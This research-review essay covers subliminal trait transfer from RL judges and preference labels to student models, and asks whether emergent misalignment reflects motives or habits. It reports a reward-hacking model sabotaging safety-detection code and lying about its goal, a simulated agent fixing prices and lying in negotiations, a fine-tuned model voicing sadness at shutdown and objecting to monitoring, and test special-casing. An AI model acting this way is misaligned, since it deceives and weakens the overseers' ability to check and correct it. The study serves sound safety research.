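Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the channel to one number per answer. Their students were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. In each run, the judge was a copy of the student's original model with a preference for one animal, which came either from a system prompt or from fine-tuning on 400 examples. The student wrote lists of invented words, or lists of numbers such as 0.12 and 3.40, and never saw the judge's prompt or any text from it. Judge $z$ scored a list $y$ by how probable it found the whole list:

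$$r_z(y)=\log p_{z}(y\mid x).$$

This is the teacher's part of the on-policy formula, summed over the list. The student trained for 80 GRPO steps, each using 256 lists in groups of eight. Lists that broke the format or contained either animal's name got the lowest score in their group.

A student's taste in animals can drift during training for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore gave each run a twin with the same starting weights and prompts, but a judge that preferred a different animal. Let $B$ be the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, averaged over 40 questions about preferences. For sloths and lemurs, the measure of transfer is

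$$S=\tfrac12\big(\Delta B_{\text{sloth judge}}-\Delta B_{\text{lemur judge}}\big),$$

where $\Delta B$ is the change in $B$ over training.

Two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals give 48 combinations. Kim and Choi dropped two because the student could not write enough valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the students moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is likely to be a fluke. An 18th narrowly missed that threshold. Six of the 18 used number lists. No combination showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

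A student that shifts "in the direction of the judge" can still end up with a weaker preference for the judge's favorite animal than it had before training, because the shift is measured against a twin trained with the opposite judge. In one experiment, Llama students wrote numbers for judges prompted to prefer either sloths or lemurs. In the first eight pairs of runs, the students' preference for sloths over lemurs fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth-loving judge and 0.77 with the lemur-loving judge. Half the difference is 0.089, one of the larger effects in the study, but a developer who ran only the student with the sloth-loving judge would have concluded that training had made it like sloths less. At least 96% of a judge's effect was the same whichever animal it preferred.

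The effects are also small. The average $S$ over the 18 combinations is 0.035, which means one student's odds of naming the judge's animal rather than the other animal are about 1.07 times its twin's. If one student were evenly split between sloths and lemurs, its twin would favour sloths 51.7% to 48.3%.

### Working through one group of scores

A small example with invented numbers shows how such a preference can get through. Suppose a group contains four lists instead of eight, and two judges score each list.

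| List | Score, sloth judge | Score, lemur judge | Advantage, sloth judge | Advantage, lemur judge | Half the difference, $d$ | $k$, student 1 | $k$, student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.0 | −30.4 | +1.37 | +1.30 | +0.04 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −32.4 | −32.0 | +0.34 | +0.56 | −0.11 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −34.0 | −34.4 | −0.34 | −0.56 | +0.11 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −36.4 | −36.0 | −1.37 | −1.30 | −0.04 | 0 | 0 |

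The judges rank the lists in the same order, and their scores for any list differ by at most 0.4. Both judges' scores average −33.2, with standard deviations of 2.33 and 2.15. GRPO uses each judge's mean and standard deviation to convert its scores into advantages.

The quantity $k$ measures how making a list more likely would affect the student's preference for sloths:

$$k(y)=\nabla_\theta B\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

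This is another product of two gradients, like the one in the first section. It depends on the student's weights, so another model would have different values for the same lists. To a first approximation, one step changes the preference by the learning rate times the sum of each advantage multiplied by its $k$. For student 1, the sum is about −5.1 with the sloth judge and −5.6 with the lemur judge. Both judges reduce the student's preference for sloths, but the sloth judge reduces it less. Half the difference between the two sums is about +0.2.

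Student 2 receives the same scores. Its sums are about −3.8 with the sloth judge and −3.3 with the lemur judge, so half the difference is −0.2. The sloth judge moves this student further from sloths than the lemur judge does.

In general, the first step separates the twins by

$$\Delta S\approx\eta\sum_i d(y_i)\,k(y_i)=\eta N\,\mathrm{cov}(d,k),$$

where $N$ is the number of lists. The second expression is a covariance because $d$ averages zero within each group. The trait passes when the lists that one judge favours more than the other does also tend to be the ones that move this particular student towards the trait.

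Kim and Choi tested whether the transfer depends on the difference between the judges by scoring every list with both of them. They split the reward into the average of the two scores, $c$, and half the difference, $s$, and trained on $c+\alpha s$, which equals the original reward when $\alpha=1$. Training on the average alone ($\alpha=0$) removed the transfer in both combinations they tried, though the students moved about as far from their starting point as before.

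That result is less informative than it appears, because with $\alpha=0$ the twins receive identical rewards and only chance can separate them. Doubling the difference is a stronger test of the account, but the results were inconclusive. The estimate of $S$ rose from 0.073 to 0.118 in one combination and fell from 0.089 to 0.045 in the other, and neither change was significant.

When the researchers replaced each group's eight scores with fixed values from −3.5 to +3.5, keeping the same order, the trait transferred about as strongly as before in both combinations, so transfer doesn't require the judge's exact scores. Eight lists have 40,320 possible orders, so an order carries about 15 bits.

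### Four places where a trait can stop

Kim and Choi divide the transfer of a trait from the judge to the student's behaviour into four stages, and it can fail at any of them.

They call the effect of the judge's preference on its scores emission. To measure it, they compare how much scores differ between judges that prefer different animals ($V_{\text{diff}}$) with how much they differ between judges that prefer the same animal but have different wordings or training seeds ($V_{\text{same}}$), and take $\Lambda=\log(V_{\text{diff}}/V_{\text{same}})$. $\Lambda$ was clearly positive in 45 of the 46 combinations. With invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, mentioning an animal made the judge favour larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal, but the animals' order was unrelated to their real sizes. Much of this bias remained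 even when the prompt told the judge to hate the animal.

The number lists are better evidence of hidden transfer than the word lists, where a reader who knew about the letters might find some trace of them. In one combination, the trace was plainly visible. Early in training, 13% to 18% of Qwen's lists contained words such as "squishy" or "gooey", which the slug-loving judge scored higher than its rival did. The other 17 results remain significant without this combination.

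Absorption is the correlation between $d$ and $k$, so it measures whether a judge's preferences fall on lists that matter for this student. At the start of training it ranged from −0.47 to +0.42. In the worked example it is about +0.42 for student 1 and −0.55 for student 2. Across 40 pairs of animals with prompted judges, absorption correlated with transfer at 0.63. The sign of absorption seems to depend partly on which animal's name the student initially gives a lower probability, which a developer would probably not think to check.

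In the transfer stage, these pushes accumulate over 80 steps. The student keeps writing different lists, and its gradients change too, so a correlation at the start may not last. In one of the significant combinations, absorption was close to zero at the start and developed only during training. When Kim and Choi recomputed the gradients at saved checkpoints, the first-order formula gave the right direction of change in 59 of 60 intervals, but with the gradients from the starting point it could not predict how individual runs would end. Long and Paulo had the same difficulty choosing which random numbers to mask.

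Within a pair of animals, differences between random seeds account for 96% to 98% of the variance in $S$, so a single training run provides almost no evidence about whether a judge passes on its preference.

The evidence is weakest for behaviour, the last stage. $B$ measures the probability of an animal's name inside a fixed answer, which can change without altering what the student writes when it answers freely. Kim and Choi sampled free answers in twelve combinations. The share naming the judge's animal rose in two of them, by about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points on the same half-difference scale as $S$, but neither increase is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In most of the others, the change was close to zero. A larger $S$ also didn't guarantee a larger change in answers. The sloth–lemur students had about twice the transfer of a comparable warbler–slug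 group, but only the warbler–slug group's answers changed. In that group, the shift had extended to the capitalised singular, the form in which the student would usually answer.

The four stages help identify where a trait stopped, but with four possible points of failure, they can explain almost any result after the fact. The combination with the highest absorption, +0.42, had no detectable transfer after 16 pairs of runs. A rule based on absorption correctly classified 57% of the combinations as significant or not, while calling all of them non-significant would have been right for 61%. Absorption predicts the size of the effect better than it predicts whether a test will detect it.

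### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi had developed their account on animals, so a fairer test is whether it also works for other traits. They prompted judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and gave each twin a judge that loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi then asked each student about its style and compared the probabilities of answers such as "I am harsh" and "I am gentle".

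The table shows the average $S$ after 80 steps, divided by its standard deviation across 40 pairs of runs. A positive number means the student moved towards its judge's preference relative to its twin, and a dagger marks a significant result.

| Judge's preference | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude over polite | −0.06 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.57† |
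| Harsh over gentle | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.95† | +0.62† |
| Persuasive over neutral | +0.10 | +0.51† | +0.42† | −0.41† |

The judge's disposition correctly predicts the direction of four of the six significant results, but the other two go the opposite way. In the group with the rude judge and Qwen's number lists, students of the rude judge described themselves as more polite than students of the polite judge did. Kim and Choi attribute the reversals to changes in alignment between judge and student during training.

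The figure of 0.95 is large compared with the variation between runs. If $S$ is roughly normally distributed, about five pairs in six would show a shift in the judge's direction. The change in behaviour was much smaller. The rate at which students would choose the judge's trait in forced-choice questions, calculated from the probabilities they gave to the options, changed by at most one percentage point. These answers also describe the student's own manner, and a student that is slightly more likely to call itself harsh may not treat users any more harshly.

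The three combinations with the weakest absorption, all with Llama as the student, showed no transfer at any point. The other nine first moved in the direction that absorption predicted, which supports the account. But a much simpler rule, that effects become significant with Qwen and not with Llama, predicts significance about as well. It is correct for 11 of the 12 combinations, compared with 10 for absorption, because all six Qwen combinations reached significance at some point in training and only one Llama combination did.

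### When the judge is a different model

In all these experiments, the judge was built from the student's own base model. Kim and Choi repeated the 46 animal combinations with the judges swapped, so that Qwen judged Llama and Llama judged Qwen, and none showed significant transfer. Kim and Choi then tried 8-billion-parameter judges from both families on eight combinations that had worked before. None of those 16 tests showed significant transfer, even when the larger judge came from the student's own family.

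The judges' preferences still affected their scores about as much as before, and the students still changed a lot during training. But the new judges favoured different lists from the student's own judge (the correlation was at most 0.12), so they rarely gave high scores to the ones that would have moved the student towards the trait. This resembles the earlier finding that a preference for owls doesn't normally pass through numbers to a model with different origins.

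The result doesn't rule out a small effect. The average $S$ was 0.002 for judges from the other family, with a confidence interval from −0.001 to 0.005, compared with 0.016 for the student's own judges. Judges from both families also favored the letters in animal names. Among Qwen's word lists, absorption under the Llama judge still predicted the little transfer that occurred. Two models might have more in common when judging meaningful text than when judging invented words.

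This is reassuring for many developers, since the judge is often a larger or separate model. It is less reassuring when a model grades its own answers or an earlier copy of the model grades them.

The reward was also unusual. Most judges write a verdict, such as a mark out of ten, but Kim and Choi rewarded lists for being probable under the judge. This reward is sensitive to tiny differences that a written mark would probably round away. In the worked example, the judges' scores were about −30 and differed by only 0.4, so a judge marking those lists out of ten could easily give both sets the same marks.

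### A choice between two answers

The narrowest channel is a preference label. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral Qwen2.5-7B write five continuations of each list of numbers. Another copy of the model acted as the judge and calculated the probability of each continuation $y_j$ twice, with a prompt to love a certain animal and with a neutral prompt:

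$$\Delta s_j=\log p(y_j\mid x,\text{love prompt})-\log p(y_j\mid x,\text{neutral prompt}).$$

The continuation with the highest $\Delta s_j$ became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. The researchers trained the student on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO. They also trained a student with the labels swapped and a control whose judge used only the neutral prompt. They tested the students by asking them to choose a favourite from five animals and measuring the probability of each option.

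| Animal | Normal labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

For cats and lions, reversing the labels reversed the effect, as one would expect if the labels carried the preference. SFT on the preferred lists alone produced gaps of only 1.2 to 2.3 points. DPO also learns from the rejected list, so each pair pushes the student by roughly the difference between the two lists' values of $k$.

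For each prompt, the judge picks the best and worst of five lists. There are 20 ways to do that, so its choice can carry up to 4.3 bits. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per sample, which counts only the label on a pair that has already been chosen. The choice is also made by subtracting the judge's preferences under a neutral prompt from its preferences under the trait prompt, which cancels most of what it would prefer in any case. Kim and Choi left that shared part in, and it was far larger than the trait's effect. An ordinary preference judge wouldn't subtract its neutral preferences either, so its labels would carry the trait with much more noise.

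The study's margins of error also reflect only variation among 50 test questions, not among training runs. Given how much individual runs differed in Kim and Choi's experiments, the panda result could be a weak effect or none at all. After a second round of labelling and training, the gaps grew for all three animals with SFT but shrank for all three with DPO.

Magistrali and colleagues then tried something closer to ordinary practice. The judge saw two lists and had to say which one better reflected its "inner preferences". They asked in both orders, averaged the judge's probabilities for the two replies, and trained the student with DPO as before. They then counted the questions on which the student with normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student with swapped labels. If the preference had passed, this should have happened on well over half of the questions.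 When the judge's preference came only from its prompt, it happened on 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas.

A rate of 0% means that the two students differed consistently in the wrong direction, since no difference would give a rate near 50%. But all the questions compare the same two students, so a single accidental drift could produce the whole result. With a judge that had been fine-tuned to have the preference and also had the prompt, the rates were 2%, 84% and 62%. A stated choice can perhaps transmit a strong preference sometimes, but not reliably, and not always in the direction the judge prefers.

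Neither set of experiments tests a judge that writes marks for answers to ordinary user requests. Written marks would probably transmit less of a trait than exact probabilities do. But in Askin and colleagues' experiments, requests for advice transmitted far more of the trait than mathematics did, because a good answer about medicine conflicts with a misaligned teacher's tendencies more than a correct proof does. A judge with a hidden preference could likewise affect ordinary answers more than it affects lists of numbers. Testing this would take several training runs for each preference, with judges from the student's own model family and from others.

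## Is what the model acquires a motivation or a habit of answering?

Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from single replies to prompts, and a model can praise a dictator in one reply without having any aim it would act on.

A motivation, unlike a habit, aims at an outcome. *The persona selection model* (Marks and colleagues) describes agency similarly: an agent has preferences about future states, reasons about consequences and acts to bring about the states it prefers. The paper adds that agency has no well-established definition.

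The idea can still be made precise enough to test. Suppose a model in situation $x$ can take action $a$ or action $b$, and that the choice affects whether some outcome $o$ occurs. A simple model of the choice is

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)} = \beta\,\big[P(o\mid a,x)-P(o\mid b,x)\big] + h.$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly the model favours the outcome, and $h$ covers everything else that makes $a$ more likely, such as habit or wording. If only $a$ leads to the outcome, the right-hand side is $\beta+h$. An evaluator can change the situation so that only $b$ leads to it, which gives $-\beta+h$. Half the difference between the two values is $\beta$, which is zero for a pure habit, even a harmful one.

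This swap is the most direct test, but researchers have rarely run it. Most of the evidence comes from looser versions.

| What the evaluator changes | What a habit predicts | What a motivation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | Similar prompts get similar replies | Different actions serve the same outcome |
| The consequences of actions in an agent task | The same actions as before | Whichever actions now lead to the outcome |
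| The context, with the outcome still at stake | The behaviour fades as familiar cues disappear | The behaviour continues |
| The value attached to a subject, with the subject still mentioned | Little change | The behaviour reverses |

### Sabotage and planned deception

The best evidence for a motivation is that Anthropic's reward-hacking model sabotaged safety research. Nobody had asked it to, and the weakened code would have made the model's own kind of cheating harder to detect. Evans told Qureshi that the model made a reasonable attempt at sabotage in a practical task, unlike a model that only expresses sympathy for Hitler.

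However, the model had spent its training getting around tests, and code that detects reward hacking is a kind of test. The same sabotage could come from a habit of undermining anything that checks a program. To tell this habit from a motivation, researchers could ask the model to write a detector that poses no threat to it, such as one for spelling mistakes in comments. If it sabotaged this code just as often, the habit would be the better explanation.

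Agent tasks can also show goal-directed behaviour without showing that training supplied the goal. In a simulated business that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs, but its instruction to maximise profits came from the prompt. Frame Colleague is better evidence on this point, since its emails contain no instruction to want more AI trading. A version in which the violation had no effect on AI trading would show whether the model frames the colleague to increase such trading.

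The reward-hacking model reasoned that it really wanted reward, then claimed that its goal was to be helpful. This looks like a lie chosen for its effect on the listener. But a model can write a plan to hide a goal without having learned that goal. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips", planned to keep the conversation away from paperclips, and then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal, which is a stock example from stories about AI takeover.

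The reward-hacking model's statement is better evidence of a motivation than the one about paperclips, because its training had rewarded high scores and the model also cheated and sabotaged code. But Evans cautioned Qureshi that such models "aren't that consistent". Their reasoning sometimes looks normal and sometimes just confused. A model with a stable aim might hide it, but Evans doesn't think current models are very strategic, so the inconsistent reasoning probably counts somewhat against a stable aim.

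Evans's research on what he calls value leakage gives a subtler case from Claude, a model on general release. When the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Claude may favour its developer's interests, or it may simply associate Anthropic's name with good news. Swapping which forecast encourages the investment would separate these explanations. Suppose the user says they will invest in Anthropic only if a crash is likely, because they expect the company to outlast its rivals. If Claude is trying to bring in the investment, it should now give a higher probability of a crash, whereas an association with good news should still lower it.

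### Models that describe themselves

If a model has acquired a motivation, one might hope to find out by asking it. Betley and colleagues claim in the title of a 2025 paper, *Tell me about yourself*, that language models are aware of their learned behaviours. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) covers the same subject.

An earlier study gives some reason to take such reports seriously. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. If the self-predictions relied only on facts in that data, the other models should have done equally well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

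But a model can predict its behaviour correctly without knowing the reason for it. Policies A and B from the first section write identical code with different aims, and each could predict that code perfectly. Accurate self-prediction is therefore good evidence that a model has some access to its dispositions, but it is little evidence about whether an outcome explains them.

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can give a model preferences that its training data never mentioned. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short answers in which it claims to be conscious and to have feelings while still calling itself an AI. They measured 20 preferences that the answers did not cover. The trained model sometimes said it was sad about being shut down. It also objected to people monitoring its reasoning, said it wanted lasting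 memory and more autonomy, and said it deserved moral consideration.

For this to work, the training answers must not reveal the preferences being tested. Chua warned in a reply to a reader that an answer such as "I feel angry when I am shut down" would defeat the point of the experiment. The researchers also trained controls, including a model that claimed to be a toaster and one that denied being conscious. Chua notes that the second also used short answers in the same format, so the format alone does not explain the change. The experimental model did not take on every preference on the list. Its attitudes to having a body and to being attacked by safety testers did not clearly change.

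Some of the new preferences affected what the model did. When a simulated user invited it to help write a proposal for analysing the reasoning of language models, it sometimes added clauses to protect the privacy of that reasoning. The researchers do not count this as misaligned, because the user had asked for a contribution and the model hid nothing. The model acted on its preferences only when explicitly prompted to. It did not subvert tasks, and it stayed helpful even on tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences. Either a weak preference that usually gives way to helpfulness or a habit of expressing opinions when asked would produce this pattern.

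The training may have changed one of the model's beliefs without changing its values. GPT-4.1's training data includes many arguments that conscious beings deserve protection, and those arguments apply to the model once it believes it is conscious. A commenter on the study argues that most of the new preferences follow in this way. If so, the original GPT-4.1 should recommend similar protections for a hypothetical conscious AI. The change would still matter to a developer, because a new belief can change behavior as much as a new value can.

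The model may instead be role-playing. When the researchers skipped fine-tuning and told GPT-4.1 in a system prompt to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as after fine-tuning, and by much more. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that the fine-tuning effects were larger in GPT-4.1 than in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Chua and colleagues leave role-play open as an explanation and acknowledge that many of their tests measure what models say, not what they do.

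### When the context changes

Much of the behaviour that narrow training produces depends on context. In the experiments described earlier, a few random tokens, a mention of the sea or a different system prompt could change it. This dependence is easier to explain as a response to cues than as the pursuit of an outcome.

Dependence on context doesn't settle the question, because motivations can depend on context too. A chess player tries to win only during a game, but shows that motivation by changing plans when the opponent blocks the first one. A single reply recommending cargo theft doesn't show whether the model trained on poisoned seafood recipes similarly pursues an outcome once the sea is mentioned. To find out, researchers would have to give it a longer task set at sea, with several possible routes to the same harm, then block the route it chose and see whether it tried another.

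Ordinary post-training seems to produce at least one preference that extends beyond the setting in which developers applied the training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to assign one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, then starts to announce the result. In one example, heads meant a simple probability question and tails meant a plan for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

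They repeated this with every pairing of five tasks the model prefers and five it avoids. They wrote each pairing twice, swapping heads and tails to cancel any general bias toward the word "heads", for a total of 50 prompts. The model still put most of the probability on its preferred task, whereas the pretrained model it came from gave each side about 50%. The preference appeared in the user's half of the conversation, even though post-training concentrates on the assistant's replies.

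So the result favours a preference about outcomes over a habit tied to the assistant's replies. But the model can't affect the coin by writing "heads", and it may only be predicting a conversation that goes the way the assistant would like. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes, but outside a conversation they usually see no sign of the assistant's aims. For example, when given a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a data file and continued the file.

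### Love, hate and a mere mention

If a judge's attitude passes to a student, reversing the attitude should reverse the effect. Kim and Choi tested this by replacing "You love" with "You hate" in the judge's prompt. They also tried a neutral prompt, which told the judge it had read about the animal.

The judges' bias towards larger or smaller numbers changed surprisingly little between the love and hate prompts. Across twelve animals, the size of the bias under one prompt correlated with its size under the other at 0.86 in Llama and 0.75 in Qwen. Its direction stayed the same for ten of the twelve animals in Llama and nine in Qwen. Kim and Choi conclude that the bias comes mostly from the animal's name being in the prompt at all.

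They then trained students with all three kinds of judge in six combinations of model, list and animal pair. Transfer was significant in five combinations with the love prompt, three with the hate prompt and two with the neutral prompt. The table shows the transfer $S$ for the four combinations in which changing the prompt significantly weakened it. A positive number means the student moved towards the animal in its judge's prompt, relative to its twin. In the "hate" column, a positive number therefore means the student moved towards the animal its judge was told to hate.

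| Student, list and animals | Love | Hate | Only read about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, words, warbler and slug | +0.023 | +0.002 | +0.021 |
| Llama, numbers, sloth and lemur | +0.089 | +0.016 | +0.026 |
| Qwen, words, otter and beaver | +0.038 | +0.053 | +0.002 |
| Qwen, numbers, shrew and cuttlefish | +0.021 | +0.009 | −0.006 |

None of the entries in the hate column is negative, although they should be if the students were learning the judges' attitudes. The attitude still made some difference, since the hate prompt nearly removed the effect in the first row and greatly weakened it in the second. In the third row, however, the hate prompt produced at least as large an effect as the love prompt.

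A stricter control names both animals in every prompt and changes only which one the judge is told to like. One judge's prompt is "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other's is "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." With the original prompts, scores for sloths and lemurs differed about 11% more between judges given different animals than between judges given the same animal. With the matched prompts, they differed about 2% more. In two other combinations, the figure fell from 25% to 4% and from 13% to 1%.

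Transfer also weakened, but the evidence for this is less clear. Over 48 pairs of Llama runs with matched prompts, $S$ averaged 0.018, which just missed significance ($p=0.057$). On the seeds run with both sets of prompts, $S$ averaged 0.036 with the matched prompts and 0.058 with the originals, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.12$). The attitude may therefore account for a small part of the effect.

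The results were clearer when fine-tuning gave the judges their preferences. Kim and Choi trained new judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one was better. These judges did prefer the right animal in comparisons they had not seen before. But in three combinations where the original judges had produced an average transfer of about +0.023 on the same seeds, the new ones produced about −0.017. A judge can evidently hold a preference without passing it on. (The new training examples also had a different structure from the old ones, so the wording may not be the only cause.)

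The same problem affects the experiment with harsh and gentle judges, whose prompts differed only in the adjective. A student that moved towards harshness might have responded to what the judge valued or to the word "harsh" in its prompt, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations. These results all come from models with fewer than two billion parameters. Attitude did matter in Amjith and colleagues' experiment on the colour crimson, which used a larger model.

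Emergent misalignment does much better on this test. When users requested the insecure code for teaching, the training data mentioned security holes more openly but caused almost no misalignment on the standard questions, so the subject alone can't be the cause. What the model learns therefore depends on what the code implies about the assistant's intentions. We would expect this if training can change a character's motives, although training could also change only how that character talks.

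### A character's motive or a separate pursuit of reward?

If a model acquires a motivation, that motivation might belong to the assistant character or to some other part of the network. According to Qureshi, Evans currently guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models works through personas. But he allows that reward hacking may point to a motivation to maximise reward that is not fully part of the assistant persona.

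Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect motivations to lie in the persona. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the model already has. One comparison they cite found that fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. Second, post-training teaches the model to converse in ways that a helpful person could, so adapting an existing character is probably easier for the network than building a new source of goals.

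Marks and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the persona model. RL alone has trained networks that started with random weights, and so had no characters to draw on, to play Go at a superhuman level. RL can therefore build goal-directed behaviour from scratch, and longer post-training gives it more opportunity to do so in a language model. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they say they are unsure how complete it is.

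There are also possibilities between these extremes. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it might write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob doesn't know about the Olympics, so neither character deceives users, but the system does through its rule for choosing between them. Marks and colleagues call this rule a router.

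A router could pursue reward in the same way. If RL rewards whatever passes the tests, the model might learn to bring in a careless or dishonest character whenever a task looks easy to exploit. None of its characters would need to care about reward, so researchers looking for a reward-seeking persona would find none. OpenAI's cheating o3-mini model scored 0% for broad misalignment, which would fit this explanation but would also fit an ordinary habit of special-casing tests.

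A model's apparent interest in scores is not enough to show that reward created a separate drive. Taylor and colleagues' models showed such an interest after SFT, which gives no rewards, so imitating a character who games the grading was enough to produce it. The reward-hacking model could likewise have been playing a character when it said that people would not like its real goal, since machines with secret aims are familiar from fiction.

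To tell these explanations apart, researchers could keep the programming task and its faulty tests but tell the model that the grader now gives full marks for reporting a fault and none for getting round it. A model that pursues reward should start reporting faults, provided it believes the message. A model with a dishonest character and no interest in the score should keep cheating, and so should one with a simple habit of special-casing tests. Researchers could distinguish those two outside programming, where the dishonest model might still lie but the other would have no tests to special-case.

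## Can developers predict the spread and use it to instil good dispositions?

If training on a few thousand pieces of bad advice can make a model behave worse on subjects the advice never mentions, training on a similar amount of good advice might make it behave better on them. A developer could then teach good conduct without covering every situation in training. Most of the evidence that the effects of good training spread comes from models that researchers first made misaligned and then trained to behave well again.

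### Good examples after bad ones

Askin and colleagues had trained each of their models on bad answers from one of twelve combinations of topic and task. They then trained these models further on good answers from a single combination, trying every pairing of bad and good data. This second round used 4,100 examples and the same settings as the first. They then tested the models on 240 prompts about 29 subjects.

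Most pairings of bad and good examples brought the misalignment rate close to zero, and the good examples didn't have to match the bad ones in topic or task. Similarly, OpenAI quickly repaired its insecure-code model by training it on correct health advice. The misalignment had depended more on the task than the repair did, since it was usually strongest on the kind of request used in the bad training.

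The earlier table of characters doesn't predict such an easy recovery. There, the malicious character is 50 times as likely as the helpful one to write a security hole. The helpful one is only about twice as likely to give a sound answer, because the malicious character behaves well half the time. A few thousand good examples therefore shouldn't outweigh a few thousand bad ones. But Bayes' rule ignores the order of the evidence, whereas training in stages gives the latest examples more influence, which may explain part of the recovery.

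### Aligned teachers

Distillation from a well-behaved teacher can also reduce misalignment. Askin and colleagues used the original model as the teacher and a misaligned copy as the student. They first trained the student on the same 240 ordinary prompts that they had used to pass on misalignment from a misaligned teacher. In a harder version, they trained it on 800 of the harmful answers that had originally misaligned it, but used the teacher's probabilities at each token as the targets. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to requests for advice and critique in medicine and finance.

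| Student | Before | After ordinary prompts | After harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The result with harmful text is less strange given that the student learns the teacher's probabilities instead of the text itself. At each point in a bad answer, the teacher gives most of its probability to better continuations.

Misaligned teachers were less effective: their students became more misaligned but stayed below the teachers' rates, while students of aligned teachers returned almost to the original model's level. Askin and colleagues suggest that the extensive safety training these models had already received may explain the difference, or that ordinary prompts may transmit good behaviour better than bad. Filtering could also have contributed, because they removed bad answers from the misaligned teachers' text and nothing from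 the aligned teachers' text. It can't be the whole reason, since on-policy distillation without a filter also transferred only part of the misalignment.

Some of the asymmetry may come from the way a rate measures change. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is a number $z$, and the share of misaligned answers is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Put the original model at $z=-4$, which gives 1.8%, and the misaligned one at $z=1$, which gives 73%. A student that starts from the original and covers 80% of the distance ends at 0, with a rate of 50%. A student that covers 80% of the distance in the other direction ends at −3, with a rate of 4.7%. Both have moved equally far, but the first has closed about two thirds of the gap in rates and the second about 96%. (The numbers are invented.)

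When Askin and colleagues steered a model in the artificial language instead of training it, they found that alignment was easier to damage than to restore. They extracted the main direction in which bad training had moved the activations. Adding it to the well-behaved model at five times its natural strength cut the share of aligned answers from 96% to 23%. Subtracting it from the misaligned model at three times that strength raised the share only from 55% to 64%. Whether alignment is easier to restore than to damage therefore depends on the method.

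### Restoring a disposition and creating one

None of these experiments gave a model a good disposition that it had never had. The students were well-behaved models with a small, recent LoRA change, so the good training could succeed by cancelling that change. An aligned teacher brought its student back only to the teacher's own standard. The results are good evidence that narrow misalignment is easy to reverse, but weak evidence that a developer could instil a new value by teaching it in one narrow area.

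Training on narrow data can create a trait that a model didn't have before, as when training on ninety harmless facts gave a model an identity that no developer had previously trained into it. Testing whether narrow training can also create a good disposition would take a different experiment. Researchers could take a pretrained model that has had no safety training, train it to admit its own mistakes when it gives medical advice, and check whether it also admits them when it does accounting or writes code. They would compare it with a control model trained on the same medical content without the admissions.

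Evans expects good behaviour to generalise. He told Qureshi that if a misaligned model were trained on a small set of very ethical answers in one narrow area, he would expect it to behave more ethically outside that area too. This is a prediction, and his example again starts from a misaligned model.

He also thinks the symmetry would have limited practical use. Almost any departure from what developers want counts as misalignment, whether the model admires Nazis or cares only about making paperclips. Far fewer characters count as aligned. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which runs to about 100 pages, the model is meant to be ethical and also very receptive to what users want. A thousand examples of kind and honest advice would fit many different characters, including one who lectures users and one who does whatever they ask. Evans therefore expects that developers will still need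 a complex training process.

The target also requires high reliability. Evans gives the example of a billion people using ChatGPT each month with a one-in-a-thousand chance of really misaligned behaviour. If each person ran that risk once, a million people would encounter the behaviour. Askin and colleagues collected 960 answers from each model on their broad test. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would have about a 38% chance of giving no misaligned answers in that test, so a rate "near zero" does not establish the reliability Evans has in mind.

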